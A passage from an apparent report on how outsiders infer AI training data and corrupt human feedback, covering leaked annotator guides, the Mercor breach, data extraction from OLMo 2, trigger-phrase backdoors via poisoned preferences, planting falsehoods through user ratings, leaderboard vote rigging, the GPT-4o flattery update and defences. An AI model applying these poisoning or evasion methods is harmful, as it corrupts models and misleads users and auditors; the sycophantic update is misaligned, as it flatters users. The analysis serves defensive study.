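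*Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* (2025) proposes a marker that is harder to filter out. The owner invents a person or thing and describes it in many different passages, much as Seiden's team did for visiting crawlers. Anyone can ask the model about the invention, so the test works on a chatbot that gives only answers. *Leave No TRACE* (2025) also needs only a model's outputs but is meant for fine-tuning data. The owner rewrites the dataset with a subtle statistical pattern based on a secret key, then looks for that pattern in the text the model writes.

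All these markers have to be in place before the developer collects the data, so they can't help a novelist whose book was copied years ago unless it happens to contain something like a hash.

### Proof and guesswork

In court, evidence about training data has so far come more from documents than from statistical tests. Anthropic's and Meta's use of pirated books came out through discovery, not membership inference. Outputs were relevant to whether the models could reproduce the books, but Ahmed and colleagues note that the plaintiffs in both cases failed to produce convincing evidence that they could. In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, by contrast, a German court ruled that both the text a model recites and the memorized copy inside it could infringe copyright, a ruling that was under appeal in early 2026.

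A statistical test would have to meet a high standard in court, because the other side can question every assumption behind it. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) proposes hidden markers with a known false-positive rate, designed for use in court proceedings. Even a low false-positive rate can mislead if few of the documents tested were in the training data. In Banaei's experiment, the main test wrongly flagged only 1 per cent of unused documents. If 1 in 500 candidates had been in the training data, however, more than 99 per cent of the flagged documents would have been false positives.

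A developer that denies using a dataset needs more than a test that finds no trace of it, because that test may have been too weak. *Detecting Non-Membership in LLM Training Data via Rank Correlations* (2026) offers a separate test to show that a model was not trained on a dataset.

An attacker can act on much weaker evidence than a court can. If half the candidates had been in the training data, 79 per cent of the documents flagged by the same test would have been in it. A court should hesitate to find against a developer on evidence that is wrong about one time in five. The same evidence would be useful to someone choosing a forum in which to plant text, because a mistake would waste only some posts, and they could hedge by posting on several forums.

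Some errors that would ruin a court case don't matter to an attacker. A test may wrongly flag an arXiv paper as training data because the model trained on other arXiv papers. An author who relies on that result will accuse the developer falsely, but an attacker still learns that the developer collects papers from arXiv. Similarly, CoDeC's failure to separate the two halves of a dataset is a serious problem for someone checking a benchmark score, but an attacker may only want to know whether the developer uses that kind of data.

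Like published papers, these tests reveal only data that a developer has already collected, which limits their use for reconnaissance. The attacker must also suspect a particular dataset and have a copy of it. With a closed chatbot, the attacker would leave a record of many questions, often just to confirm a source that public documents or crawler logs already suggest.

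## How are the sources of human feedback found, and what follows when they are?

Somebody has to ask for human feedback, whereas web pages exist whether or not an AI developer wants them. Wren's developer can hire raters, download judgements that others have published, or put rating buttons in its own chatbot. All three methods involve people outside the company, who talk to reporters, keep screenshots and forget to close shared folders. Most of what the public knows about feedback came from such people, and hardly any of it from statistical tests on models.

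Post-training uses little data compared with pre-training. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports that OLMo 2's post-training used 939,000 written examples, 378,000 preference pairs and 29,900 tasks that a program could mark. Eight people each making a hundred judgements a day could produce one per cent of those preference pairs, or 3,780, in a working week.

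### Four channels

Human feedback reaches developers through four main channels, which differ in how much they show to outsiders and whom they let in.

| Channel | What outsiders can see | Who can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Paid annotators | Job advertisements, leaked instructions, workers' accounts | People whom a data company has recruited |
| Public preference datasets | Every prompt, answer and judgement | Whoever the makers asked, until they publish the files |
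| Public comparison sites | Rankings, and any votes that the site releases | Any visitor |
| Ratings and chats from users | The rating buttons and the privacy policy | Any user whose settings allow it |

Paid annotators usually work through a data company, such as Scale AI, Surge AI or Mercor, that serves several developers, so one worker may see several developers' projects. Four people who reviewed Meta's chatbot conversations told Business Insider that unredacted personal data was more common in that work than in similar projects for other clients (Smith, 2025, *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information*). Meta replied that it deliberately limits the personal information contractors see.

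Public preference datasets vary in who made the judgements. In 2022, Anthropic published about 170,000 comparisons made by hired workers, and researchers still use them. OpenAssistant collected conversations and ratings from more than 13,000 volunteers before it closed in 2023. The ratings in UltraFeedback, another popular dataset, come from GPT-4. An outsider who missed the chance to contribute to these datasets can still publish a new one and hope developers adopt it.

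The best-known comparison site is LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site then reveals the models' names. LMArena ranks models by these votes and has published some of them as datasets. It also shares data with the companies whose models it tests. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the site's data. It also found that raising the share of such data in a model's fine-tuning mix from zero to 70 per cent increased the model's win rate on a test resembling the site from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. LMArena disputed parts of the study.

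An outsider can rate a model's responses as a user but can't see whether the developer trains on those ratings. An attacker needs no reconnaissance to submit feedback this way or through a model comparison site. Reconnaissance matters more with paid annotators, because an outsider would first have to learn which data company the developer uses and what that company asks of its workers.

### Documents left open in 2025

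In June 2025, shortly after Meta agreed to buy almost half of Scale AI, Business Insider reported that Scale had kept instructions for its contractors in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. The reporters read 85 documents, thousands of pages in all, about work for Google, Meta and xAI. Seven manuals that Google had marked confidential described what was wrong with its chatbot, then called Bard, and how contractors should fix it. One xAI document contained 700 prompts for improving a chatbot's conversation. Other files listed contractors' names and private email addresses, and noted which contractors Scale suspected of cheating.

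Anyone with the link could also edit some of the files. This was probably the more serious weakness, because someone who changed an instruction could have led many honest raters to judge the model's answers differently. Business Insider found no indication of a breach. Scale said it was investigating and had disabled public sharing.

A month later the same outlet obtained a spreadsheet from Surge AI, whose workers were helping to fine-tune Anthropic's models. Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites* reports that the spreadsheet had been in an open Google Drive folder until Business Insider pointed this out. According to the findings quoted in Price (2025), *Here’s the List of Websites Gig Workers Used to Fine-Tune Anthropic’s AI*, it named more than 120 websites workers could use, including Bloomberg, Harvard University and the New England Journal of Medicine,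 and others they had to avoid, such as Reddit and The New York Times. Anthropic said it hadn't known about the spreadsheet and that Surge had created it. The Mayo Clinic, Cornell and Morningstar, all on the permitted list, said they had no agreement with Anthropic to train on their material.

The European form calls for this kind of list of named sites, which large developers have not supplied. It would have helped a rights holder more than an attacker, who can't easily change what Harvard publishes. The list also covers only one vendor's work for one stage of training, so the fact that Surge's workers had to avoid Reddit doesn't show that Anthropic's crawler did.

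### The Mercor breach

Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data. In March 2026 a hacking group called TeamPCP put malicious code into LiteLLM, a free tool that connects software to AI services, and the code collected passwords and access keys from computers that installed it. Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that Mercor had confirmed it was "one of thousands of companies" affected. A second group, Lapsus$, claimed to have taken as much as four terabytes of data. It posted samples that appeared to include Slack messages, internal tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems.

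Early coverage went further than the evidence. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), drawing on a Wired report, said the intruders might have learned how Mercor's customers select and label their data. Based on court filings and the hackers' claims, it listed the stolen files as 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database and about three terabytes of interview recordings and identity documents. If those figures are right, nearly three quarters of the stolen data concerned people who worked for Mercor. None of it is clearly a customer's training data, though the source code or the database could contain project details. Soon after the breach, Kannegieter wrote in *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* that it was unclear how much annotated data, or how many secrets about the process, had leaked.

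Mercor finished its investigation in June. According to its *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), the intruder had access to some of its systems from 24 to 30 March and downloaded personal data. The Next Web's date of 27 March for the malicious LiteLLM release must therefore be too late. In a separate statement, Mercor (2026) said the breach affected sensitive information about "only a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts. According to a lawsuit, the breach exposed more than 40,000 people. Both could be true, because 40,000 is less than 1 per cent of five million.

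Mercor also said the effect on customers was very limited, because many of them run the work on their own platforms. It shared the detailed findings only with the customers concerned. The public record therefore shows that someone stole workers' personal data, but not that anyone stole a developer's examples, ratings or methods.

Mercor's customers reacted to the breach in different ways. Meta suspended its projects within days and later ended the relationship as part of a security review, according to Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*. OpenAI investigated without pausing its work, and Anthropic had not commented publicly by early April. Mercor claimed in June that "all frontier labs" had increased their work with it in the previous few months, which is hard to reconcile with Meta's departure unless Mercor doesn't count Meta as a frontier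 lab. Losing Meta evidently didn't deter investors, since in July the company was discussing a valuation of $20 billion, double that of the previous October, according to Dina (2026) in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*.

Kannegieter was mainly worried about rivals who might buy the stolen files. The hackers allegedly wanted $1 million for a copy, while Mercor was paying its contractors more than $1.5 million a day to make new data. Someone who wanted to corrupt feedback might care more about the list of workers, because the training that used the stolen ratings has probably already happened, while many of the workers will rate the next model too.

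### The people who read ChatGPT conversations

In September 2026, *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) described how hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations for OpenAI. Cox, a reporter at the technology site 404 Media, had seen instruction guides, Slack channels, users' prompts and the rating system. A worker selects a task from a dashboard, reads the user's prompt and summarises what the user seems to want. The worker then rates and critiques a set of ChatGPT answers.

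The dashboard doesn't show usernames, but it sometimes shows a summary of the person's past chatbot use, which may include where they live. OpenAI told Cox that it first runs conversations through a model designed to remove personal information, and it acknowledges that this model makes mistakes. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review.

In the leaked guides, OpenAI tells its raters that an excellent answer should be accurate and "clear, natural and appropriately warm". The contractors were also training ChatGPT to flatter people less and to avoid presenting itself as human. An outsider can use this to predict roughly how the next model will change, but not to gain access to the training pipeline.

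In this arrangement the user supplies the prompt and a contractor supplies the judgement, so neither controls both. A user who wanted to teach ChatGPT something would first need a contractor to see the conversation. If 500 contractors each reviewed 50 conversations a day, they would review 125,000 in a five-day week, or about one for every 7,000 of ChatGPT's more than 900 million users. The contractor, a stranger to the user, would then judge the answers using written instructions. A dishonest contractor could give false ratings but could not choose the prompts.

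### Recovering examples from a released model

Leaked guides reveal what a developer asked for, but they seldom include the finished examples. With an open-weight model, outsiders can get surprisingly close to those examples by having the model write them out.

Chatbots receive every conversation in a chat template, a fixed layout in which special markers show where each turn begins. Developers usually introduce the markers in post-training, so a model has met them almost entirely alongside post-training data. Barbero and colleagues reasoned that the markers might therefore bring that data back. They tested this on OLMo 2, whose training data are public:

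1. They gave the model only the markers that open a user's turn, with no question after them. The model continued by writing a question and an answer of its own.
2. They repeated this up to a million times.
3. They searched the 939,000 written examples for the closest match to each text the model had produced.

The result depends on what counts as a match. The usual approach is to count how many single-character edits would turn one text into the other:

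string similarity = 1 − (number of edits ÷ length of the longer text)

A string similarity score above 0.9 normally counts as memorization. In one case, OLMo 2 produced a multiple-choice question asking for the value of 12³ × 6⁴ ÷ 432. The training set contains the same question with the same correct answer, 5184, but different wrong options and slightly different wording around the explanation. The similarity score was only 0.699, so the question wouldn't count as memorized under the usual rule.

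The team used embeddings instead. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If each list is scaled to length 1, the score for two lists u and v is the sum of the products of their entries:

embedding similarity = u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₙvₙ

The two versions of the maths question scored 0.986, above the researchers' chosen threshold of 0.95. Almost none of the model's output seemed to be memorized when measured by string matching. Barbero's team estimates that string matching undercounts the recoverable data at least tenfold, because small changes to numbers, options or layout lower the score without making an example less useful.

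The tenfold figure depends on the thresholds, and the team chose 0.95 by reading samples and judging which were clearly the same. Embedding scores also tend to be high for any two texts of the same general kind. When the model started from only an end-of-text marker, with no sign of a user's turn, its texts still had an average best score of 0.857, compared with 0.892 with the full opening. A school maths problem that scores 0.95 could be a near-copy or another problem of a very common type. That difference matters to a rights holder trying to prove copying, but not to a competitor who wants training data.

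To see how useful the recovered data were, the researchers fine-tuned one copy of OLMo 2 7B on the original examples and another on about 930,000 recovered ones.

| Test | Trained on the original examples | Trained on recovered examples |
|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 73.8% | 78.5% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 61.2% | 60.5% |
| Competition maths (MATH) | 20.8% | 17.1% |
| Following precise instructions (IFE) | 66.2% | 50.3% |

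The copy did about as well on most tests but much worse at following precise instructions, perhaps because the model had produced few examples of that kind. Google's Gemini 2.5 had filtered and processed the recovered examples beforehand, so Gemini may account for some of their quality.

Reinforcement learning also leaves traces of its training questions, even though it rewards correct answers and never directly trains the model to predict the questions. Open-Reasoner-Zero, an open model trained this way on public maths problems, reproduced some of those questions word for word. For certain questions, the probability that the model would write them rose about a millionfold during this training, from about 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵, and Barbero and colleagues don't know why.

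The method doesn't work directly on closed chatbots because the company's software puts the markers around whatever a user types, so a user can't send the model an opening marker with nothing after it. The paper leaves open whether someone could imitate the markers in ordinary text. Step 3 also requires the real training data, which is secret for many open-weight models as well. Without that data, an outsider could collect plausible examples but couldn't tell the near-copies from the inventions. For example, the researchers got realistic-looking questions out of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 but could only say that they resembled post-training data.

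The experiments also did not try to recover OLMo 2's preference pairs. A recovered example can show what a developer taught its model, but it includes no record of who wrote or rated it.

These findings also affect anyone who trains a model on another model's answers, a common practice called distillation. If the first model repeats its training examples, the second learns from them too, even if its developer has never seen the original dataset.

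### Poisoned preferences

What could a dishonest rater do? In the classic method, a reward model gives each answer a score, and the difference between two scores predicts which answer people will prefer. If answers A and B score *a* and *b*:

probability that people prefer A = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

A refusal that scores 2 points more than a harmful answer should be preferred 88 per cent of the time. An attacker planting a backdoor wants to reverse that gap, but only when the prompt contains the trigger phrase.

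Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, simulated an annotator who adds a trigger phrase to harmful requests and marks the harmful answer as the better one. They used Anthropic's public comparisons and Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. When they poisoned 0.5 per cent of the data, the reward model's accuracy at spotting the harmful answer fell from 75 to 44 per cent when the phrase was present, which is worse than chance.

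Corrupting the chatbot itself was much harder. The reward model only steers the chatbot's later training, and the backdoor reliably survived that stage only when the attacker controlled about 5 per cent of the comparisons. Their attacker wrote the prompts as well as the ratings, which the contractors in Cox's report can't do.

Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the chatbot directly on the preference pairs, a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO). OLMo 2 was trained this way. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, found that poisoning 0.5 per cent of the data could be enough to produce harmful behaviour with DPO, whereas training with a separate reward model required poisoning at least 4 per cent. Their attacker could pick out the pairs with the most influence on training, which an ordinary rater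 cannot do.

Attackers can also poison feedback to promote or discredit a name, rather than to produce harmful answers. In *Best-of-Venom* (2024), Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues added preference pairs that favoured answers praising or criticising a chosen name. When the added pairs equalled 1 to 5 per cent of the original dataset, the model began to mention the name with the intended slant. An advertiser or political campaign might find this more tempting than a backdoor, and a reviewer might not notice anything wrong with the individual pairs.

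The table converts these shares into numbers of pairs for a dataset the size of OLMo 2's.

| Share poisoned | Pairs out of 378,000 | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1,890 | Misleads a reward model; can corrupt a chatbot trained with DPO |
| 1–5% | 3,780–18,900 | Makes a chatbot favour or disparage a chosen name |
| About 5% | 18,900 | Plants a backdoor that survives the classic method |

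If 1,000 raters shared the work equally, an attacker would need five of them to control 0.5 per cent of the pairs and 50 to control 5 per cent. A rater acting alone would control only 0.1 per cent.

The conversion assumes that the effect depends on the share of poisoned preferences rather than their number. With poisoned pre-training documents the absolute number mattered more, at least for simple backdoors, and the same could be true here. Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) found in *PoisonBench* that the effect of poisoned preferences grew with the logarithm of their share, and that larger models weren't reliably more resistant. This result doesn't show which quantity matters, because in a dataset of fixed size the share and the number rise together.

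### Ratings from users

For a long time outsiders could only guess whether a chatbot's thumbs buttons had much influence. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI explained that the update had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT as an additional reward signal. It thought that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Users tend to like praise, and without anyone attacking the system, their honest ratings had apparently helped to change a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

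A few months later, Hilel, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) showed in *LLM Hypnosis* that ratings could also teach a model specific invented facts, fake financial news and insecure coding habits. The attacker could only write prompts and rate answers, as an ordinary user can. The attacker got the model to state a falsehood in some of its answers and rated those answers above the truthful ones. After preference training on the ratings, the model became more likely to state the falsehood in response to prompts that contained nothing suspicious.

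Even a rating of only "good" or "bad" can teach a model a particular fact, because the developer trains on the whole answer attached to the rating, and the attacker has influenced that answer.

The experiment assumes that the developer trains on users' prompts and ratings more or less as they arrive. A commercial developer may sample a small fraction of them, have contractors rate the answers again, or use ratings only to find conversations worth studying. The researchers also did the training themselves, so nobody has shown that the attack works on Wren's real counterparts. An attack would probably work best on an obscure subject, since few honest ratings would counteract the attacker's.

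### Votes on comparison sites

Comparison sites turn votes into scores with the same formula as a reward model, on a different scale. On the scale LMArena uses, a model that wins a share *p* of its contests against another leads it by:

lead = 400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p))

Suppose two models have been compared 10,000 times and one leads by 10 points. It has won about 5,144 comparisons and lost 4,856, so 288 extra votes for the other model would erase the lead. A real ranking uses votes from comparisons among all the models, but the example shows why closely ranked models can easily change places.

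The leaderboard site hides the models' names until after the vote, so an attacker has to recognise a model by its answers. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) identified models this way with more than 95 per cent accuracy. In their offline simulation of the site, roughly a thousand votes were enough to move a chosen model up or down the ranking. They assumed that the site didn't stop the attacker from voting, though they say the real site tries to.

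An attacker trying to raise a model's rank on Chatbot Arena rarely gets to vote on that model. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) says a given model appears in about 1 per cent of contests, because the site had more than 190 models. At that rate, an attacker might have to sit through 30,000 contests to cast 300 useful votes. But the site calculates all the scores together, so votes on other models, including close rivals, also affect the target's rank. Using about 1.7 million past votes, the team found that strategies based on this could raise a model's rank with only hundreds of new votes, less than 0.06 per cent of the past total.

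Careless voting also distorts rankings. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) estimated in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* that a model's rank could move by up to five places if 10 per cent of votes were of poor quality.

None of these experiments tested whether rigged votes change a model that later trains on them. LMArena released a set of about 140,000 votes in 2025. Based on the shares in the poisoning studies, an attacker would need to control about 700 of them for the most vulnerable training method and 7,000 for the classic one. The smaller number is within reach of the campaigns that Min's team simulated. However, votes meant to promote a model would mostly teach a preference for that model's style. To plant a backdoor, the attacker would need harmful answers to vote for, and on a comparison site both answers come from models that usually refuse.

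### Limits, second opinions and delay

The simplest defence is to limit how much any one person can contribute. If Wren's developer accepts at most 0.1 per cent of its comparisons from each rater, five raters would have to work together to supply 0.5 per cent. This works for hired workers whose identities the data company has checked. On a public site, one person can open many accounts, and casting a thousand votes at ten per account takes only a hundred accounts. LMArena already limited how fast people could vote and tried to block bots when Huang and Nasr's team began working with it. The site then started adding logins and more bot tests, which the researchers expected to make an attack substantially more expensive.

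A developer can also ask several people to judge the same pair. Suppose dishonest raters make up a share *f* of the workforce, the developer assigns three raters to each pair at random, and the majority decides. The dishonest side wins with probability:

3f²(1 − f) + f³

If *f* is 5 per cent, this comes to about 0.7 per cent. An attacker with enough raters to plant a backdoor under the classic method would no longer have enough, but might still succeed against DPO. This protection requires three times as much rating. The calculation assumes that honest raters recognise the bad answer, which is likely when the answer contains instructions for a crime and much less likely when it praises one brand of car.

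It is hard to tell bad faith from ordinary disagreement by checking how often raters agree. The raters OpenAI used to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, agreed with each other about 73 per cent of the time (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). A rater who judged 95 per cent of pairs honestly and always disagreed with colleagues on the rest would still agree with them about 69 per cent of the time. That gap would reach two standard errors only after around 600 comparisons that a second rater had also judged. Even then, about 23 in every 1,000 honest raters would look just as suspicious by chance. A low agreement score is therefore a better reason to review a rater's work than to dismiss the rater.

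Anomaly detection looks for patterns across many contributions, such as new accounts that all favour one model or a rare phrase that keeps appearing in pairs where raters preferred a harmful answer. It is fairly well suited to catching Rando and Tramèr's attack, because a trigger has to recur to work. The slanted pairs in *Best-of-Venom* have no trigger, and a developer might not think to count how often the preferred answer mentions a particular company. An attacker can also spread votes over so many accounts that none looks odd, so this defence depends on accounts being hard to get.

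Delay gives the other checks time to work. If Wren's developer holds ratings for a month before training on them, it can discard everything from accounts it bans in the meantime. Holding a Wikipedia snapshot for a day has a similar purpose, but there volunteer editors find and fix the bad edits. Nobody does this for ratings, so a delay achieves little unless the developer examines them. It also means that new complaints affect the model a month later.

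Some poison will get through, and a developer can look for it in the finished model. In 2024 Rando, Tramèr and colleagues ran a competition in which entrants received five models with planted backdoors and had to find the trigger phrases. The best entrants found phrases almost as effective as the planted ones, partly by looking for tokens whose embeddings differed most between models. Unlike the entrants, a developer checking Wren would not know whether it had a backdoor or what kind, and would usually have no set of otherwise similar models to compare it with.

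## Which data sources can a developer hide?

Outsiders learn about training data from things that leave the company, such as a paper, a crawler's visit, a tokenizer, a model's answer or a contractor's screenshot. Wren's developer can try to close each of these channels, a practice known as source obfuscation. MITRE recommends some of this in its catalogue, where it advises organisations to limit public releases of data, model designs and saved models that are the same as or similar to those they use in production. The reason, according to PromptRiskDB's page on datasets, is that having less data in public makes it harder for an adversary to target models trained on the same or similar data.

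Wren's developer can keep its own files private, but it can't stop others from accessing Common Crawl or Wikipedia. For shared sources like these, it can only hide that it uses them, or how it uses them.

### Saying less

The easiest measure is to publish nothing about the data beyond what the law requires. This denies outsiders the information that is easiest to get, although nobody seems to have measured how much it slows an attacker. The developer's old papers remain useful to outsiders for as long as it keeps using the same sources.

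MITRE also suggests withholding researchers' names and department structures, because outsiders may use them to infer which datasets a developer uses. If Wren's developer hires three specialists in Korean court records, a reader of its staff page can guess that it uses those records as data.

Developers can also use code names and confidentiality agreements to limit what workers and suppliers reveal. A code name keeps the customer's name out of job advertisements and file titles, and an agreement gives the company grounds to sue someone who discloses confidential information. Neither measure prevents leaks. No one could tell from the name "Project Lily" that the project involved reading ChatGPT conversations, but a reporter still saw its internal documents.

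The more people know a secret, the harder it is to keep. If each person independently has a 1 per cent chance of leaking it in a year, the probability that ten people keep it for the year is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 per cent. For 1,000 people, it is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. The 1 per cent is invented, and real leaks often come from one badly configured folder. But the calculation suggests that a developer has little hope of hiding instructions it gives to a thousand raters, and a fair chance of hiding a setting that ten engineers know.

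### Letting someone else collect

A developer can keep its name out of websites' logs by buying pages from a scraping company, downloading an archive or using a search engine's index.

An intermediary hides who wanted the page, but a marker planted in the text stays there. Seiden and colleagues used such markers to link chatbots to Google's crawler. Their experiment concerned retrieval. An intermediary probably hides more when the text is used for training, because the marker then has to survive the filters and the model has to memorise it.

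Using an index built by someone else costs money and gives the developer less control. The index may lag behind the live web, and the developer can't easily check whether anyone altered a page before it arrived. The developer also takes on legal risk. Reddit, for example, has sued both Perplexity and its alleged suppliers.

### Tokenizers

A developer can spoil estimates based on its tokenizer by using another company's tokenizer or by training its own on a separate sample of text. Using a separate sample hides less because, as Zhang and colleagues note, the sample still reflects what the developer chose to include. For example, a company that expects Korean customers will want its tokenizer to include Korean tokens.

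If a poorly matched tokenizer splits Wren's text into 5 per cent more tokens, training and every later answer will take roughly 5 per cent more compute.

If a model's weights are public, using a different tokenizer may not be enough to hide its data sources. *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026) uses the lengths of token embeddings to estimate how often particular tokens appeared in a model's pre-training data. One model it studies is Qwen3.8, whose developer has not said how much text it used. The model has 248,077 tokens, but its embedding table has 248,320 rows. The 243 spare rows are padding that no text can select, so they show what the embedding of a never-seen token looks like. The study estimates the frequencies of ordinary tokens from public text and uses them to fill in the rest of a curve relating embedding length to frequency. An investigator can then use the curve to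 estimate how often other tokens appeared.

The method needs only a small part of the model, which for one MiniMax model was a 4.9-gigabyte download. But the curve depends on a guess about the mixture of English, Chinese, code and other text, and the study reports results for six such guesses. Training settings also affect embedding lengths, as critics of the gpt-oss analysis pointed out. The method gives at best a rough count, but the count comes from the model's own training, so a developer can't remove it by changing the tokenizer's sample.

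### Weights and probabilities

A developer who keeps the weights private prevents outsiders from inspecting them and from comparing the model before and after fine-tuning. *Evading Data Contamination Detection for Language Models is (too) Easy* (Dekoninck, Müller and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four levels of access: to a model's text only, to its text and token probabilities, to its weights, and to its training data, which normally only the developer has.

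Hiding a model's probabilities and showing only its text may hinder an investigator surprisingly little. *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (Yin, Morris and colleagues, 2026) compares tests that need different levels of access to the model. In one, which needs only text, the tester gives the model the beginning of a passage, collects many continuations and measures how much of the real ending they contain. Another needs the weights, because the tester trains the model further, rewarding it for reconstructing the ending. Passages from the original training data should be easier to reconstruct.

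| Texts tested | Text only | Best test using probabilities | Best test using weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books (Llama 2 7B) | 0.736 | 0.633 | 0.784 |
| arXiv papers (Olmo 3 7B) | 0.815 | 0.711 | 0.924 |
| Closely matched Wikipedia pages (Qwen2 7B) | 0.543 | 0.506 | 0.606 |

The figures are AUCs, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. For the books and the arXiv papers, the texts outside the training data were newer than those inside it, which can inflate every score. The Wikipedia comparison controls for this better, and the text-only test scored only slightly above guessing on it. In all three cases, withholding the weights lowered the tester's score more than withholding the probabilities did.

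MITRE recommends that developers withhold or round confidence scores, but its current entry covers predictive systems, such as classifiers, and is meant to stop people from copying or fooling them. MITRE recommends query limits more generally, but warns that they may not help against attacks that need few queries or that run on a downloaded model.

### Blocking recitation

A developer can stop a chatbot from repeating its training data word for word by checking each answer before the user sees it. By 2022, GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, offered a filter that blocked suggestions matching about 150 characters of public code.

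Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, built a stricter version to find out what even a very good filter would miss. It works while the model is writing:

1. The model proposes its next token.
2. The filter joins that token to the nine before it and looks the sequence up in an index of the training data.
3. If the sequence is there, the filter sets the token's probability to zero and the model picks another.

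The index is a Bloom filter, a compact structure that never misses a stored sequence but occasionally reports one that isn't there. The index for the 800-gigabyte Pile took up 1.6 gigabytes because the team stored only sequences that occurred at least ten times. Storing every sequence would have taken 40.5 gigabytes.

The filter reduced copying, but a model barred from one token often produced a near-equivalent, such as "&" for "and", and continued the memorised passage. When the researchers counted close as well as exact copies in unfiltered output, apparent memorisation rose by up to a factor of two. They chose the threshold for a close copy by reading examples, and warn that people might not recognise every passage that meets it as a copy.

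Copilot's own filter had the same weakness. It blocked a famous piece of code from a video game, but let the same code through when the request used French variable names. Even without such prompting, Copilot's output sometimes passed the filter because its capital letters or spaces differed from the original.

A filter blocks the exact recitation that a rights holder would most like to show a court, but it lets through altered versions that a reader might still recognise. The filter may also reveal what was in the training data. If Wren switches to odd synonyms whenever it nears the end of a certain poem, the poem is probably in the filter's index, which its developer built from the training data.

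Stopping a model from reciting a text and hiding that the text was in its training data are separate problems. A filter that blocks exact copies doesn't stop an outsider from measuring the model's loss on a text to infer whether the model was trained on it. Conversely, *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) notes that a guarantee against membership inference doesn't stop a model from producing a memorised string, which may have come from outside the protected data.

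### Removing duplicates

Deduplication removes repeated copies of a text before training, which gives the model fewer chances to memorise it. Most developers already do this to save computing, so using it for concealment takes almost no extra work. It is quite effective against trap sentences and other markers that rely on repetition.

Deduplication doesn't remove the trace of a text that appears once. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) planted secret strings in a model's pre-training data 1, 4 or 16 times. Leakage depended on the number of copies, but there was some even with one copy and with four. Deduplication also leaves thousands of different articles from the same newspaper untouched, and these are enough for a test that adds up faint signals across a whole archive.

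### Rewriting the data

A developer can have another model rewrite a page and then train on the rewrite instead of the original. Many developers do this to improve quality. It also violates the assumption behind most membership tests, that the model was trained on the same words the tester has.

Dekoninck and colleagues considered a developer who cheats by training on benchmark questions. They fine-tuned five models on ordinary instructions mixed with half the questions from each of four benchmarks, either in the original wording or as rephrased by GPT-4. They tried seven tests of whether a model had trained on a particular question, each set to wrongly flag 5 per cent of the questions left out of training. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B.

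| Benchmark questions in the fine-tuning data | Score on those questions | Caught by the best test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.1% | – |
| Original wording, five times each | 92.7% | 39.6% |
| Rephrased, five times each | 64.0% | 7.5% |

Guessing would have caught 5 per cent, so rephrasing hid the cheating almost completely. A test for whole benchmarks also failed to detect the rephrased questions. On a set of school maths problems, it gave a contamination score of 0.14 to the clean model, 0.82 to the model trained on the original questions and 0.12 to the model trained on rephrased questions.

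Rephrasing the questions also removed much of the benefit. Across the five models, the original questions raised scores by 36 percentage points and the rephrased ones by 13. A developer who mainly wants the facts in a text may lose less than a cheat, who wants the exact questions.

*On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (Ertan, Böge and colleagues, 2026) tested that case. A language model wrote three paraphrases of each prose passage from sources such as Wikipedia and arXiv, and the researchers kept the one that best combined similar meaning with different words. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on the chosen paraphrases, then ran eight membership tests on it using the original wording.

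When fine-tuning changed only a few parameters, paraphrasing the training data lowered the average AUC from about 0.68 to 0.58. Removing names, numbers and dates as well lowered it to about 0.53. The AUC of the strongest test, which compares the model with a second one, fell from 0.84–0.92 to 0.67–0.75. When the team retrained all the parameters instead, AUCs were still 0.7 to 0.8 after paraphrasing. Ertan and colleagues conclude that these tests can't serve as evidence on their own, because an accused developer could have paraphrased the data.

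There is weak evidence that paraphrasing the data did not make it less useful. Models acting as judges gave an average score of 52.8 to answers from the model trained on paraphrases and 49.5 to answers from the model trained on the originals. The evidence is weak because the untrained model scored 47.8, so training on either version barely changed the scores.

Rewriting also takes computation. Training on a token takes roughly three times as much computation as reading or writing one, so having a model of Wren's size read and rewrite the entire dataset would add about two thirds to the computation needed for training. A model one tenth as large would add about 7 per cent.

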